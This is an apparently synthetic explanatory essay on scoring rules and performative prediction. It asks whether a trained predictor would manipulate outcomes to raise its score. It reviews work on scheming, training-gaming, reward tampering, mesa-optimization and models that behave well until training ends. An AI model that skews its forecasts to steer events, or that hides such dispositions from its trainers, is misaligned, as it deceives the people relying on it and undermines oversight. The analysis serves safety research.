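# Does a trained predictor pursue the scoring rule it was trained on?

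## Scoring rules, and forecasts that change what they predict

A scoring rule is a function that assigns a number to a probability forecast once the outcome is known. Meteorologists and economists use such rules to judge forecasters, and engineers use nearly the same functions to train machine-learning models. Theorems describe how a forecaster who wants the highest expected score will report: honestly if the forecast cannot affect the outcome, and often dishonestly if it can. People act on predictions, and their actions change what happens, so these theorems would be a reason to worry about AI systems built to predict if those systems wanted the highest expected score. But a model trained to do well on a scoring rule need not have that goal. If it doesn't, the theorems give no reason to expect manipulation from it, and no guarantee that it will be honest.

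### Models, losses and training

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It computes an output from an input, and a predictor's output is one or more probabilities. Training sets the parameters using a loss, a number that measures how bad the model's output was on a given example. Gradient descent, the standard method, calculates how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moves all of them a little in the direction that lowers the loss. After a very large number of these steps, the engineers stop and keep the resulting function. The procedure uses the loss only to determine which way to move the parameters, and never gives it to the model as an instruction.

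In supervised training, each example comes with its answer. To train a model to predict whether crowdfunding campaigns reach their targets, a developer would collect several thousand finished campaigns, give the model each description, and compute the loss from the model's probability and the recorded result. Large language models get most of their training in much the same way, from text that people have already written. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the loss depends on the probability it assigned to the token that came next. All these outcomes were fixed before training, so the model's outputs during training cannot change them.

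Reinforcement learning trains a model with rewards instead of recorded answers. The model produces an output, and a person, a program or another model then assigns it a numerical reward. Policy-gradient methods make outputs more likely in proportion to the reward that followed them. Because the reward comes after the output, it can depend partly on how the output affects the world, which is impossible when a model is scored against past data.

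### Rules that reward honesty

A forecaster reports a probability p for an event that either happens (y = 1) or does not (y = 0), and receives a score S(p, y) once the outcome is known. S(p, q) denotes the average score for reporting p when the event has probability q. The scoring rule S is strictly proper if, for every q, reporting p = q gives a higher average score than any other report. A forecaster who believes the probability is q and wants a high score therefore does best, in expectation, by reporting q.

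Many natural-looking rules fail this test. Suppose the score is the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Someone who believes an event has probability 0.7 expects a score of 0.58 from reporting 0.7 and 0.70 from reporting 1, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

Under the quadratic rule, S(p, y) = 1 − (p − y)², forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting what they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has a 0.7 chance of happening, reporting 0.7 earns 0.91 if it happens and 0.51 if it does not, for an expected score of 0.79. Reporting certainty that it will happen has an expected score of 0.70. Up to a constant and a sign, this rule is the Brier score, which dates from a 1950 paper on verifying weather forecasts.

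The logarithmic rule scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. This rule is also strictly proper, but much harsher at the extremes, since a forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens scores minus infinity. The usual loss for language models is the negative of the logarithmic score. Training therefore scores a language model's forecast of each token with a strictly proper rule, which is why theorems about such rules looked relevant to AI in the first place.

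All strictly proper rules have a common form, which Gneiting and Raftery described in 2007. Let G(p) be the average score of a forecaster who reports p when p is the true probability, and let g(p) be the slope of G at p. Then

S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)(q − p),

and the rule is strictly proper exactly when G is strictly convex, that is, when its graph curves upward everywhere. In a picture, the report p selects the tangent line to G at p, and the forecaster's average score is the height of that line at the true probability q. Tangents to an upward-curving graph lie below it except where they touch. A misreport therefore always costs something, namely the gap between the line and the curve at q.

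For the quadratic rule, G(p) = 1 − p(1 − p), which equals 1 at p = 0 and p = 1 and falls to a minimum of 0.75 at p = 0.5. So an honest forecaster scores better on events that are nearly certain than on coin flips. This does no harm as long as the forecaster cannot influence q. In a 1956 paper, J. McCarthy explicitly assumed that neither the forecaster nor the client can influence the event. Most later work makes the same assumption without stating it.

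### When the forecast moves the outcome

A performative prediction is a forecast that changes the probability of the outcome it forecasts. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) describe this influence with a function f, where f(p) is the probability of the outcome once the forecaster has announced p. A forecast with f(p) = p is called a fixed point, because it remains accurate after it has influenced the outcome. They use fixed points as their standard of honesty, arguing that a client can rely only on a forecast that remains accurate after publication.

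Their work was motivated by the "oracle AI", a proposed design for a safe system that answers questions about the world without acting in it. They assume throughout that the expert, human or machine, chooses its report to maximize expected score. We call such a predictor a score maximizer, as opposed to a truthful reporter, which states the probability it believes, whatever score that brings.

A score maximizer now picks p to make S(p, f(p)) as large as possible. In the common form this is

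S(p, f(p)) = G(p) + g(p)(f(p) − p).

The slope of this expression in p is g′(p)(f(p) − p) + f′(p)g(p), because the two remaining terms, g(p) and −g(p), cancel. At the best report, unless it lies at 0 or 1, the slope is zero, which gives

p − f(p) = f′(p)g(p)/g′(p).

The left side is the amount by which the forecaster misstates its belief. On the right, f′(p) is how strongly the forecast affects the outcome, g(p) is how much the forecaster gains if the outcome becomes more likely, and g′(p) is how sharply the rule penalizes errors near p. If the forecast doesn't affect the outcome, f′(p) is zero and the forecaster reports what it believes.

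Suppose a website publishes a forecast of whether a crowdfunding campaign will reach its target. Donors like to back projects that look likely to succeed, so each extra percentage point in the forecast adds a fifth of a point to the campaign's chance of success. If the forecast is p, the chance is f(p) = 0.56 + 0.2p. A truthful reporter would announce 70 per cent, because 0.70 is the only fixed point, where the forecast equals the chance it produces.

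For the quadratic rule, g(p) = 2p − 1 and g′(p) = 2, so the condition becomes 0.8p − 0.56 = 0.2p − 0.1, and p = 0.767. At that report the campaign's real chance is 0.713, so the score maximizer tells the public 77 per cent while believing 71. It gains from overstating the chance because the quadratic loss, 1 − S, is the sum of the squared error (p − f)² and f(1 − f), which measures how unpredictable the outcome is.

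| Report p | Chance after the report, f(p) | Squared error | Unpredictability | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.600 | 0.680 | 0.0064 | 0.2176 | 0.7760 |
| 0.700 | 0.700 | 0 | 0.2100 | 0.7900 |
| 0.767 | 0.713 | 0.0028 | 0.2045 | 0.7927 |
| 0.833 | 0.727 | 0.0114 | 0.1986 | 0.7900 |
| 1.000 | 0.760 | 0.0576 | 0.1824 | 0.7600 |

Exaggeration makes success more likely and so makes the outcome easier to predict. Up to a point, this raises the score more than the loss of accuracy lowers it, and any report between 0.70 and 0.833 scores better than the honest one. But the gain is tiny, 0.0027 on a score of 0.79. Scores on single campaigns vary so much that an observer comparing honest and exaggerated reporting would need roughly 50,000 campaigns under each before the difference in average score reached twice its standard error. An ideal maximizer who already knows f has a real incentive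 to exaggerate, but a forecaster who had to discover that incentive by trial and error would find it very hard to detect.

The logarithmic rule gives a similar answer with a smaller distortion: a report of about 0.752 against a belief of 0.710.

The campaign is an instance of what Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, calls drift, where the probability moves some fraction of the way toward the forecast. Chan shows that under drift, for every strictly proper rule, the honest report is not even a local optimum unless the starting probability is 0, 0.5 or 1. Forecasters exaggerate in whichever direction the event already leans. He also treats the opposite case, reversion, where a confident forecast makes the event less predictable: told that their candidate is nearly sure to win, voters stay at home. There his forecasters shade their reports toward the middle. (His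 benchmark in both cases is the probability before publication. Under reversion that number is usually no longer accurate once someone has published it, so the result there is about a different standard of honesty from the fixed point.)

Chan's proposed remedy is an audit whose expected penalty grows with the distance between the report and the original probability. In the campaign example, a penalty equal to the squared distance lowers the best report from 0.767 to 0.725, and one ten times as large lowers it to 0.704. No penalty of this kind lowers it to 0.70, because the gain from shading the report exceeds the penalty when the deviation is small enough. Full honesty requires paying the forecaster a fixed amount and relying on the audit alone as the incentive. For a human expert, that amounts to a salary plus the threat of an investigation. Chan concedes that it is unclear how to impose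 an audit penalty on an algorithm, and the scheme also requires an auditor who can tell what the true probability was.

### How general the problem is, and how large

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the problem in the campaign example can arise for any strictly proper rule and any fixed point strictly between 0 and 1. In each case, they construct a world that only dampens the forecast's influence and has no other fixed point, yet gives a different report a higher expected score. They start from a world in which every forecast comes true. There the forecaster would choose the forecast with the highest G, and some forecast always has a higher G than the given fixed point. They then weaken the forecast's influence very slightly, which leaves the given point as the only fixed point. By continuity, the other forecast still has a higher expected score.

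Their stronger theorem is that optimal reports are almost never fixed points. In the two-outcome case, if an honest report p strictly between 0 and 1 is optimal, the condition above requires f′(p)g(p) = 0. Either f′(p) = 0, so small changes in the forecast have no first-order effect on the outcome's probability, or g(p) = 0, so G is flat at p (0.5 for the quadratic rule). If f is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, the probability that either holds at a fixed point is zero.

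This is correct, but "almost never" can mislead. The theorem's assumptions give zero probability to worlds in which the forecast has no effect, yet most forecasts, including weather forecasts, ordinarily have no effect on what they predict. The theorem also doesn't establish how large the misstatement is, so the error bounds matter more in practice.

For a yes-or-no event, let L be the steepest slope of f, the most that the true probability can move per unit of movement in the forecast. The misstatement |p − f(p)| is then at most L times the largest value of |g/g′|, so under any reasonable rule it is small when the forecast has little influence on the event. The bound is L/2 for the quadratic rule and about 0.22L for the logarithmic one. For the campaign, where L = 0.2, the bounds are 0.10 and 0.045, and the actual errors are 0.053 and 0.041. If L is below 1, dividing the misstatement bound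 by 1 − L gives a bound on the distance between the report and the fixed point.

With two outcomes, a designer who knows L can choose a scoring rule that reduces the error below any chosen limit, though not to zero. The bound on the error depends on the ratio g/g′. For an exponential slope, g(p) = e^(Kp), that ratio is 1/K everywhere, so a larger K gives a smaller bound. With K = 20, the crowdfunding forecaster would report 0.7125 and believe 0.7025.

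But this rule penalizes a small error about nine million times as heavily when the true probability is near 0.9 as when it is near 0.1. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has this defect, because the unevenness must grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. They suspect that a model trained on such a rule would predict badly wherever the penalties for error are small.

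With three outcomes, even this method fails. The proof follows a contour line of G, along which the honest score stays constant, and constructs a world in which moving the report along the contour shifts the true distribution toward higher scores. No choice of G removes all such contours, so for a given strength of influence, some error remains under any rule. The error established by the proof is small, however. It is roughly 0.013 times L for weak influence, which would be under 0.003 in a world as responsive as the crowdfunding one. The theorem excludes a perfect rule but doesn't establish whether a tolerable one exists for many outcomes.

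To see what errors are typical, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts over five outcomes under the quadratic rule. They generated 1,000 random linear worlds, dropped 52 in which the search for the best report had not finished within two minutes, and measured the error in the other 948. The mean Euclidean distance between the report and the resulting true distribution was 0.100, and half the cases fell between 0.042 and 0.138. An error of 0.100 could be, for instance, about seven percentage points too much on one outcome and seven too little on another. The general bounds were very loose in these simulations. The position of the fixed point predicted the error better than the strength of the influence did, and errors were larger when the fixed point was far from an even spread over the outcomes.

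Outcomes in the random worlds are extremely responsive to what the forecaster announces. The averages imply a typical L of about 0.56, nearly three times that of the crowdfunding example. A public forecast about a bank or an election might conceivably influence its subject this much, but one of the millions of answers a language model gives in a day usually would not. The simulation shows that the distortion need not be negligible where influence is strong, but it was not designed to show how often that happens.

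### Several forecasts that would all come true

Some worlds have more than one fixed point, and a score maximizer then has a preference between futures. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI publishes the probability that a certain bank will suffer a run. Depositors read it and decide whether to withdraw their money, so that

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would each be accurate once published, so a truthful reporter could give any of the three. A score maximizer would not choose 0.6, because G curves upward and a fixed point between two others therefore never scores best of the three. Under the quadratic rule, announcing 0.6 scores 0.76, while announcing either 0.1 or 0.9 scores 0.91. A score maximizer therefore has an incentive to move the bank toward whichever future is easier to predict, and a nearly certain collapse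 is as predictable as nearly certain safety.

The quadratic rule gives honest forecasts of collapse and of safety the same expected score. If dishonest forecasts are also allowed, the rule favors collapse, the worse outcome. The forecaster gets the highest available expected score, 0.946, by announcing that the run is certain, which makes its probability 0.946. The best expected score from a reassuring forecast is about 0.922.

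The exponential rules do no better here. They keep the report close to some fixed point, but their G rises steadily across the scale. Such a rule favours the 0.9 forecast by an enormous margin if it is written in terms of the probability of a run, and the 0.1 forecast if it is written in terms of the bank's survival. Whoever chooses the rule therefore also chooses the outcome, perhaps without noticing. Oesterheld and colleagues also describe learning procedures that end at fixed points without ranking them, because they adjust the forecast while holding the outcome's probability constant.

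### Forecasting "what if" instead

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, start from a worse case, in which no accurate forecast exists at all. A health agency forecasts whether an epidemic will bring many infections. If the forecast exceeds one half, the government orders social distancing and infections stay low; otherwise it does nothing and they soar. Every possible number is wrong. (A fixed point always exists when f is continuous, but here f jumps.)

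A forecaster can avoid this problem by making a separate forecast for each case, such as many infections without distancing and few with it. Both can be true, and publishing them makes neither false. More generally, a forecast of an outcome given some intermediate variable stays accurate after publication if it affects the outcome only through that variable and no hidden factor affects both the variable and the outcome. A crowdfunding site that forecast success given the sum pledged in the first week would violate the second condition, because a project's quality affects both early pledges and final success. A large first-week sum is weaker evidence of quality after an optimistic forecast than after a pessimistic one, so the site would have to condition on quality too.

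Even where conditioning works, so that accurate forecasts exist, ordinary scoring rules do not reliably elicit them. Suppose a client wants some event to happen and can take action A, which gives it a probability of 0.5, or action B, which gives it 0.25. The client takes whichever action has the higher forecast. If the forecaster reports both probabilities honestly, the client takes A, and the forecaster's expected quadratic score is 0.75. If the forecaster instead reports 0.2 for A and is honest about B, the client takes B, which raises the forecaster's expected score to 0.81. Nobody will detect the lie about A, because the client does not take A. Boeken and colleagues take this example from Othman and Sandholm's work on decisions based on forecasts.

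Their impossibility theorem shows that the forecast for the action the client does take can also be false. It applies to any rule under which a slightly wrong forecast of an easily predicted event outscores a perfect forecast of a hard one. Under the quadratic rule, for example, forecasting 0.2 for an event of probability 0.1 scores 0.90 on average, while a perfect forecast of a coin flip scores 0.75. If the client responds to honest reports with an action that leads to the coin flip, and to the false report with one that leads to the easier event, the forecaster scores higher by reporting falsely. No ordinary scoring rule of this kind can prevent this when its designer knows nothing about how forecasts lead to actions.

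Boeken and colleagues offer two ways around the theorem, both of which need information that an ordinary scoring rule doesn't. The first is for clients who always take the action that looks best by their own utility, a numerical measure of how much they value each result. The forecaster's reward is the client's realized utility plus a strictly proper score, scaled down so that it can never outweigh the difference in expected utility between two actions. In the example, with a utility of 1 if the event happens and a scale of 0.2, the average reward is 0.65 for an honest forecast and 0.41 for the lie about A. The forecaster now has a reason to help the client choose well, and the added score makes the forecast for the chosen action exact. False forecasts for the rejected actions still go unpenalized if they don't change the choice. To set the scale, the client must also know in advance roughly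 how much the actions differ in expected utility.

The other solution removes the reward for predictability. The client subtracts an estimate of the unpredictability from the quadratic loss, which leaves the squared error, the only part that reflects the forecaster's honesty. The crowdfunding forecaster's best report is then exactly 0.70, and all three fixed points in the bank's case score the same. The estimate has to be unbiased, and Boeken and colleagues give formulas for this with yes-or-no and continuous outcomes. The formulas need at least two independent outcomes under the same forecast for every action taken. A site that publishes the same forecast for many similar campaigns could meet this requirement, but a newspaper that writes about one bank could not.

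## The case for expecting a trained predictor to maximize its score

In the bank example, the newspaper's AI chooses its forecast to maximize its expected score. A theorem can simply assume this aim. But a real newspaper would use a trained model, and applying the theorems to that model requires the further premise that training on a scoring rule produces a model that maximizes expected score under that rule.

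Together, the theorems and this premise imply that the model will be honest where its forecasts have no influence and will manipulate where they have some. These two conclusions need very different amounts of support, so they should be assessed separately.

### Why honesty needs less than manipulation

Under the quadratic rule, an inaccurate forecast lowers the score by the square of its error, on average. If a model's average score on a large set of finished crowdfunding campaigns is 0.0004 below the best achievable score, its root-mean-square error is 0.02, and at most 4 per cent of its forecasts can be wrong by more than ten percentage points. This holds whether the model wants a high score, wants something else or wants nothing. A low loss under a strictly proper rule guarantees that forecasts are accurate on average, over cases like those in the data.

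Strictly speaking, that is accuracy, whereas honesty is a match between what a model reports and what it believes. Oesterheld and colleagues assume in a footnote that one can ascribe explicit beliefs to an AI model, so that it makes sense to call its reports honest. Someone who only wants good forecasts of rain can ignore this distinction and doesn't need to settle what the model pursues.

The training record alone doesn't support the conclusion about manipulation. If every training outcome was already fixed, no training example shows what the model does when its forecast can change the outcome. In the crowdfunding example, a model that would give the honest forecast of 70 per cent and a model that would give 77 per cent can have identical training records. To predict the 77 per cent forecast, we need to know something about why the model forecasts well.

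The strong version of the premise is that the model represents the score internally and chooses forecasts for their expected effect on it. The weak version is that the model behaves roughly as if it did. On past data, the weak version means little more than that the model's forecasts are accurate. It implies manipulation only if the model keeps behaving this way when its forecasts can influence outcomes, which needs a separate argument.

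### What the theorems take for granted

Oesterheld and colleagues assume that their expert maximizes its score and that the expert, but not the client, knows the influence function f. Knowing f is a demanding condition for a trained model. Data from before the model existed contains no reactions to its forecasts, so the model would have to infer those reactions from how people reacted to other forecasters.

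For most of their paper, Oesterheld and colleagues use f(p) to mean the beliefs of a highly capable expert. They also mention a second reading, in which f(p) is the real distribution from which engineers draw training samples and the question is which forecasts the training procedure rewards. The expression S(p, f(p)) looks the same on both readings, so it is easy to mistake a claim about what a knowledgeable maximizer would report for a claim about what a trained model will report. In an appendix on training, they warn that a model may optimize a different objective on new predictions, even if training set the right incentives on its examples.

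Researchers use the term inner alignment when a model pursues the objective that engineers trained it on. The prediction of manipulation depends on inner alignment, which is unusual for a safety argument, because this particular danger arises only if the model has learned its training objective faithfully.

Chan describes his prediction game as a way to model any advisor, human or not. He finds an incentive to manipulate in the game, but that incentive comes from the scoring rule and the situation, so we can't tell from the game whether a given model responds to it.

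The argument for manipulation by predictors has the same structure as a related theorem about shutdown, but a stricter premise. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) proves that a trained agent is likely to avoid shutdown when it faces that choice in a new situation, assuming the agent learned one of the goals consistent with the rewards it received in training. That assumption allows many different goals, whereas the argument for manipulation requires the predictor to have one in particular.

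### Low loss over very many cases

Engineers score a large language model on an enormous number of tokens, from text on nearly every subject. A habit that helps with weather reports doesn't help with chess commentary, and may hurt. A system that aimed for low loss would use whatever worked on each kind of text, and so would do well on all of them. Since gradient descent keeps changing the model to lower the loss, one might expect it to eventually produce such a system.

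Carlsmith (2023) gives a careful version of this argument in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might perform well in training as a way to gain power later. He uses "reward" loosely, for whatever feedback signal training uses to update the model, and explicitly includes next-token prediction error. He treats the claim that a model will come to seek reward as a substantive hypothesis that the structure of training doesn't settle, and he cites Turner's objection that models trained with rewards need not have reward as their goal. But he thinks it natural to give the hypothesis a privileged place, for two reasons.

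One is simply that goals close to reward do in fact produce highly rewarded behavior. The other is that developers can expose goals that come apart from reward. If a model is curious, they can put it in a situation where following its curiosity earns little, and further training will then weaken the curiosity. A predictor with a taste for optimistic forecasts would run into the same trouble with every batch of failed campaigns. A goal of getting a high score survives all tests of this kind, because pursuing it well is what passing them consists of. (It is not the only survivor. A predictor that wanted to state the true probability would pass on the same data.)

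This argument assumes that the model has goals, and that the goal of scoring well improves its forecasts. The second assumption is less obvious than it looks, because a model that wants a low loss still has to learn how storms move, and once it has learned that, it can output the forecast without wanting anything. The goal could still help the model find a good method for an unfamiliar kind of case. Training favors that ability to the extent that the training data keeps including unfamiliar cases, as it does for language models, up to a point.

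The large number of training cases adds little support for the claim about manipulation. Suppose that one training case in ten thousand responded to the model's forecast as strongly as the crowdfunding campaign does. A score maximizer would gain 0.0027 over a truthful reporter on each of those cases, or about 0.00000027 on average over all cases. If the outcomes were already recorded, it would gain nothing. So the argument makes a good case for the weak claim within the range of the training data, but for the strong claim it gives only a reason to take the hypothesis seriously, which is roughly the weight Carlsmith gives it.

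### Choosing what to compute

Langosco, in *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, considers the model's internal workings instead. He argues against the idea that an oracle AI would be safe. He uses "consequentialist" to mean a system that pursues its objective like a maximizer of expected utility and considers a wide range of actions, without ignoring any route to the objective. His opening example is a model that predicts what a camera will record. The most accurate model possible would seize the camera and feed it a blank picture forever.

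A natural objection is that engineers will train a model by gradient descent on existing data, rather than give a perfect optimizer the objective "maximize accuracy." If they are careful, they won't act on any of the model's outputs until training is over, so it never has a chance to learn manipulation.

Langosco doubts that this is enough. A sufficiently general predictor will know that people act on its forecasts after deployment, and can work out the consequences of a manipulative one. He grants that the predictor won't necessarily exploit this knowledge, but argues that it acquired such general abilities only because they improved its predictions.

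Well before it could escape its constraints, such a predictor would be making thousands of small decisions every second about which inputs to attend to, which computations to run first, and whether to keep thinking or answer now. Training has tuned all these decisions toward low loss. Langosco thinks that if the system later becomes able to take over more computing power or influence the outcome, the natural generalization is that it will use these new options for the same purpose.

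The part of Langosco's argument about computation is plausible, especially for models that write out long reasoning before they answer, since they have to decide when to stop. It suggests that a strong predictor will contain something that reasons about means and ends. But training tuned only decisions about how to find out an outcome that was already fixed. Those decisions fit the objectives "get the highest score by any route" and "match the outcome, whatever it turns out to be" equally well. A system with the second objective might allocate its computation very resourcefully and still never treat the outcome as something to change. Langosco's argument holds only if the tuned decisions generalize from finding out the outcome to changing it.

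In a footnote, he calls the generalization a default assumption for someone who doesn't know any better, and says he is not sure enough to state that it will happen. He also lists as a separate problem that a trained system is not guaranteed to literally optimize prediction, especially after a jump to superhuman ability. He presents this as another danger, because the system might have learned something worse, but it is also a reason against using the scoring-rule theorems to predict what the system will do.

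In the comments, one reader objects that the argument imagines giving a prediction task to a fully formed consequentialist, whereas engineers fit a model to past observations and extrapolate. To state this formally, let L_m(μ) be the loss of a new model μ on data collected while an older model m was in use. Engineers fit μ by lowering L_m(μ) with m held fixed. A model that wanted to make the world predictable would try to lower L_μ(μ), its loss on data that its own deployment produces, but nobody computes the gradient of that loss. Langosco answers that he had assumed an even more restricted setting from the start, in which the model has no effect on the training data. He still considers that setting dangerous, because a highly capable system could work out how to influence the data without having practiced.

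The reader then argues that if part of the model starts to shade its predictions to make later ones easier, the gradient weakens that part because the shaded predictions are less accurate. If training also rewarded the later benefit, this might outweigh the penalty, but on recorded data there is no later benefit.

In the crowdfunding example, suppose past campaigns of one type succeeded 70 per cent of the time. A model that forecasts 0.767 for them, as the score maximizer would for a live campaign, scores 0.0044 worse per forecast on average than one that forecasts 0.70. Every small move back toward 0.70 raises its score, because the recorded outcomes don't include the extra success that an exaggerated forecast would bring to a live campaign.

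Langosco replies that a dangerous model need not distort its predictions during training. While it is weak, it doesn't know how to do better than predict well. Once it is strong enough to understand its situation, it has a reason to keep predicting well until training ends. Its record throughout training is therefore the same as a harmless model's, which leaves no difference for the gradient to correct.

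The reader's answer is that far too many models would have a perfect training record, including one that predicts well in training but crashes in deployment, and one that predicts well in training but then displays a picture of a paperclip. Nobody expects gradient descent to find those models, so we need a reason to expect it to find the consequentialist. There is also a reason to expect that it won't, since gradient descent moves through a series of half-working models, and a half-working consequentialist would sometimes wrongly conclude that training was over, try to manipulate, and be penalized. Not planning to influence the world at all seems easier to learn than planning to do so and hiding it.

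This exchange leaves the burden of proof on Langosco's side. Training penalizes any departure from the best prediction that occurs during it, and a developing manipulator would probably produce some. But training cannot penalize a disposition that never affects the model's predictions during training. A model could acquire general means-and-ends reasoning for good reasons, begin to consider its own influence only after deployment, and so never have been penalized for doing so. Whether this happens depends on how the model generalizes, and the argument about computation shows only that one way of generalizing looks natural.

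### Aiming at the score on purpose

Both arguments so far apply to models that know nothing about their own training. A model that does know about it could pursue a high score more deliberately, by working out how its evaluators assign scores and producing what scores highest. Carlsmith calls this training-gaming. It requires what he calls situational awareness, which is the model's understanding of the process that is training it. He compares such models to engineers who work for good performance reviews instead of trying to make good widgets. Some of these engineers value the reviews for their own sake, and others want the raise that follows. He calls models that value the score for its own sake "reward-on-the-episode seekers", where an episode is roughly the stretch of time over which training pressures the model to perform.

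A predictor can do better in training by aiming at the score than by aiming at the truth. Suppose the crowdfunding site's database records a campaign as successful once it reaches its target, even if half the donors later prove to have used stolen cards. On those campaigns, a model that tried to forecast real success would score worse than one that tried to forecast the database entry. Wherever records and reality differ in some regular way, training favors the model that predicts the records. However, a model could also learn this regularity from the data without representing that it was being scored.

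A reward-on-the-episode seeker is the closest match in this literature to the theorems' score maximizer, but the match is only approximate. In the theorems, the forecaster's only means of influence is its report. Carlsmith's category also includes models that would tamper with the recorded outcome or the number stored in memory, depending on which part of the scoring process they target. He expects these variants to generalize very differently and asks for experiments instead of more speculation.

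He distinguishes between a model that pursues the score it will actually receive and one that pursues the score it would receive if its developers selected the case for evaluation. This matters a great deal for deployed predictors, because developers never score most of their forecasts. A model that pursues actual scores gains nothing by exaggerating an unscored forecast, although it might try to get the forecast scored. One that pursues hypothetical scores would exaggerate as the theorems predict. Whether the strong claim implies manipulation in ordinary use therefore depends on which score the model pursues.

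The definition of an episode causes a further difficulty. Carlsmith defines an episode as lasting only as long as training would penalize a model for ignoring consequences. A predictor trained on recorded outcomes could ignore every consequence of its forecasts without penalty, so by this definition the episode ends as soon as it makes the forecast. It is then unclear whether a model that seeks its score on the episode would care how readers react.

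The behavioral selection model is a more general way to think about which motives remain after training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* explains that this approach assesses each "cognitive pattern", a piece of internal processing that drives behavior, by how much its actions in training cause training to keep it. Patterns that do well on this measure are more likely to drive behavior after deployment. Fitness-seekers do well because they aim at being kept, or at something close to it such as reward. Schemers aim at being kept because it will give them power to pursue a long-term goal. Kludges are collections of narrower aims that happen to produce well-rewarded behavior on the training data.

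If there is a single best way to behave in training, the best versions of all these patterns behave that way during training and differ afterward. In the bank example, a fitness-seeking predictor that still wanted the score would announce that the run was certain. A schemer would announce whatever served its long-term goal, and a kludge would give whatever forecast its habits produced, perhaps a base rate adjusted for recent news. The post argues that a kludge tuned to the training data is unlikely to pursue highly unprecedented strategies competently. Influencing the outcome would be such a strategy for a predictor trained only on fixed outcomes.

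The behavioral selection model therefore supports the weak claim during training and treats the strong claim as one of several plausible hypotheses. It does not estimate how likely each pattern is. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* also acknowledges that the model omits some factors, above all the effect of an AI system's own reflection and deliberation on its motives, which might be the main cause of those motives.

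In *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode*, Anders and Alex compare models that seek reward within the episode with models whose reward-seeking extends beyond it. They judge the first type more likely, though they say it isn't obvious which type the near future will bring. Their main reason is that reinforcement learning favors on-episode seekers, particularly when training is online or involves several agents. A predictor trained only to fit recorded outcomes has not been under that pressure. But most language models that people consult for forecasts went through reinforcement learning after their training on text, so the case for score-seeking is stronger for them than for a pure predictor. However, the reward they might have learned to seek is usually a rating of the whole answer or a check that a task succeeded, which need not be a proper scoring rule.

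## Why a low training loss does not fix what a model pursues

Training loss depends only on a model's outputs, so two models that produce the same outputs in different ways get the same loss. They may still behave differently when circumstances change. Most of the vocabulary for this problem, including the term "inner alignment", comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019).

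### Having a purpose and having a goal

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish between a system's intended purpose and the goal, if any, that the system itself pursues. A bottle cap has a purpose, because a designer went through possible shapes until one held the water in, but the cap doesn't search for anything. They reserve the word "optimizer" for a system that searches through possible outputs or plans and picks those that score high on an objective represented explicitly inside it. Whether a model is an optimizer therefore depends on the algorithm it runs and can't be determined from its behavior alone.

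Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through parameter settings. "Risks from Learned Optimization" calls it the base optimizer, and calls the loss or reward it optimizes the base objective. If the trained network also runs a search, it is a mesa-optimizer (from a Greek word for "below", as the opposite of "meta"), and whatever it searches for is its mesa-objective. The term "mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole network, not to a part of it with its own goals.

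For a predictor, the base objective is the scoring rule. A score maximizer searches possible reports for the one with the highest expected score, so it would be a mesa-optimizer whose mesa-objective matches the base objective. A truthful reporter may also search, for instance through explanations of the evidence, but once it has a probability, it reports that probability without searching over possible reports.

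Hubinger and colleagues describe the relation between the two objectives like this:

θ* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)].

Here θ stands for the parameters and π_θ for the model's policy, the rule by which it turns inputs into outputs. Training selects the parameters whose policy is best by the base objective, O_base. The model selects the policy that is best by its own objective, the mesa-objective O_mesa, which training never evaluates. Two mesa-objectives that lead to the same policy on the training data therefore get the same score.

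Some tasks don't call for a mesa-optimizer at all. A few simple rules suffice for perfect tic-tac-toe, whereas strong chess programs search through moves. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a toy model. Training has P bits of optimization power to spend, where one bit is enough to halve the set of remaining candidates. The task contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. If the model itself does x bits of search in each situation, and it costs training c(x) bits to build such a model, the total applied to each situation is

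(P − c(x))/N + x.

Training must spread its tuning across all N situations, while the model can apply its whole search to the one it faces. Another bit of search is therefore worth adding as long as it takes fewer than N bits of tuning to produce.

A model that forecasts only crowdfunding campaigns faces few kinds of task, and habits learned in training could be enough for all of them. A language model that predicts text of every kind faces a huge number. Much of that text also comes from people, who pursue goals, and a model that can represent how people plan might use the same computation to make its own plans. But gradient descent works by small improvements, and a search procedure may not help until most of it is in place. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those that existed then, and they thought it would be hard to tell whether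 a given network was one.

### Agreement that ends with training

A mesa-objective is pseudo-aligned if it agrees with the base objective on the training data but not in every later situation. Suppose an agent gets a reward for reaching a door, and every door in its training mazes is red. An agent that seeks red things will score perfectly in those mazes, but will later walk past a blue door to reach a red object.

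Color is a proxy, something that accompanies the base objective in training. In another example, a cleaning robot wants dust in its vacuum cleaner. It cleans well until it discovers that it can vacuum up the soil in a potted plant. A network might also represent the right objective slightly inaccurately. In what Hubinger and colleagues call suboptimality alignment, a mistake keeps a misaligned system useful. They imagine a robot that wants as little stuff as possible to exist and cleans because it falsely believes that cleaning destroys the dirt. Similarly, a predictor that wanted campaigns to succeed would forecast well if it believed that accurate forecasts helped them most, until it learned that donors give more when forecasts are optimistic.

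More varied data can separate a proxy from the real objective, but training may not use all the information in the data. Suppose pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward depends on the lamp. The timing of the reward shows that it depends on the lamp rather than the button. But a model that pursues button presses behaves exactly like one that pursues light, so training cannot select between them.

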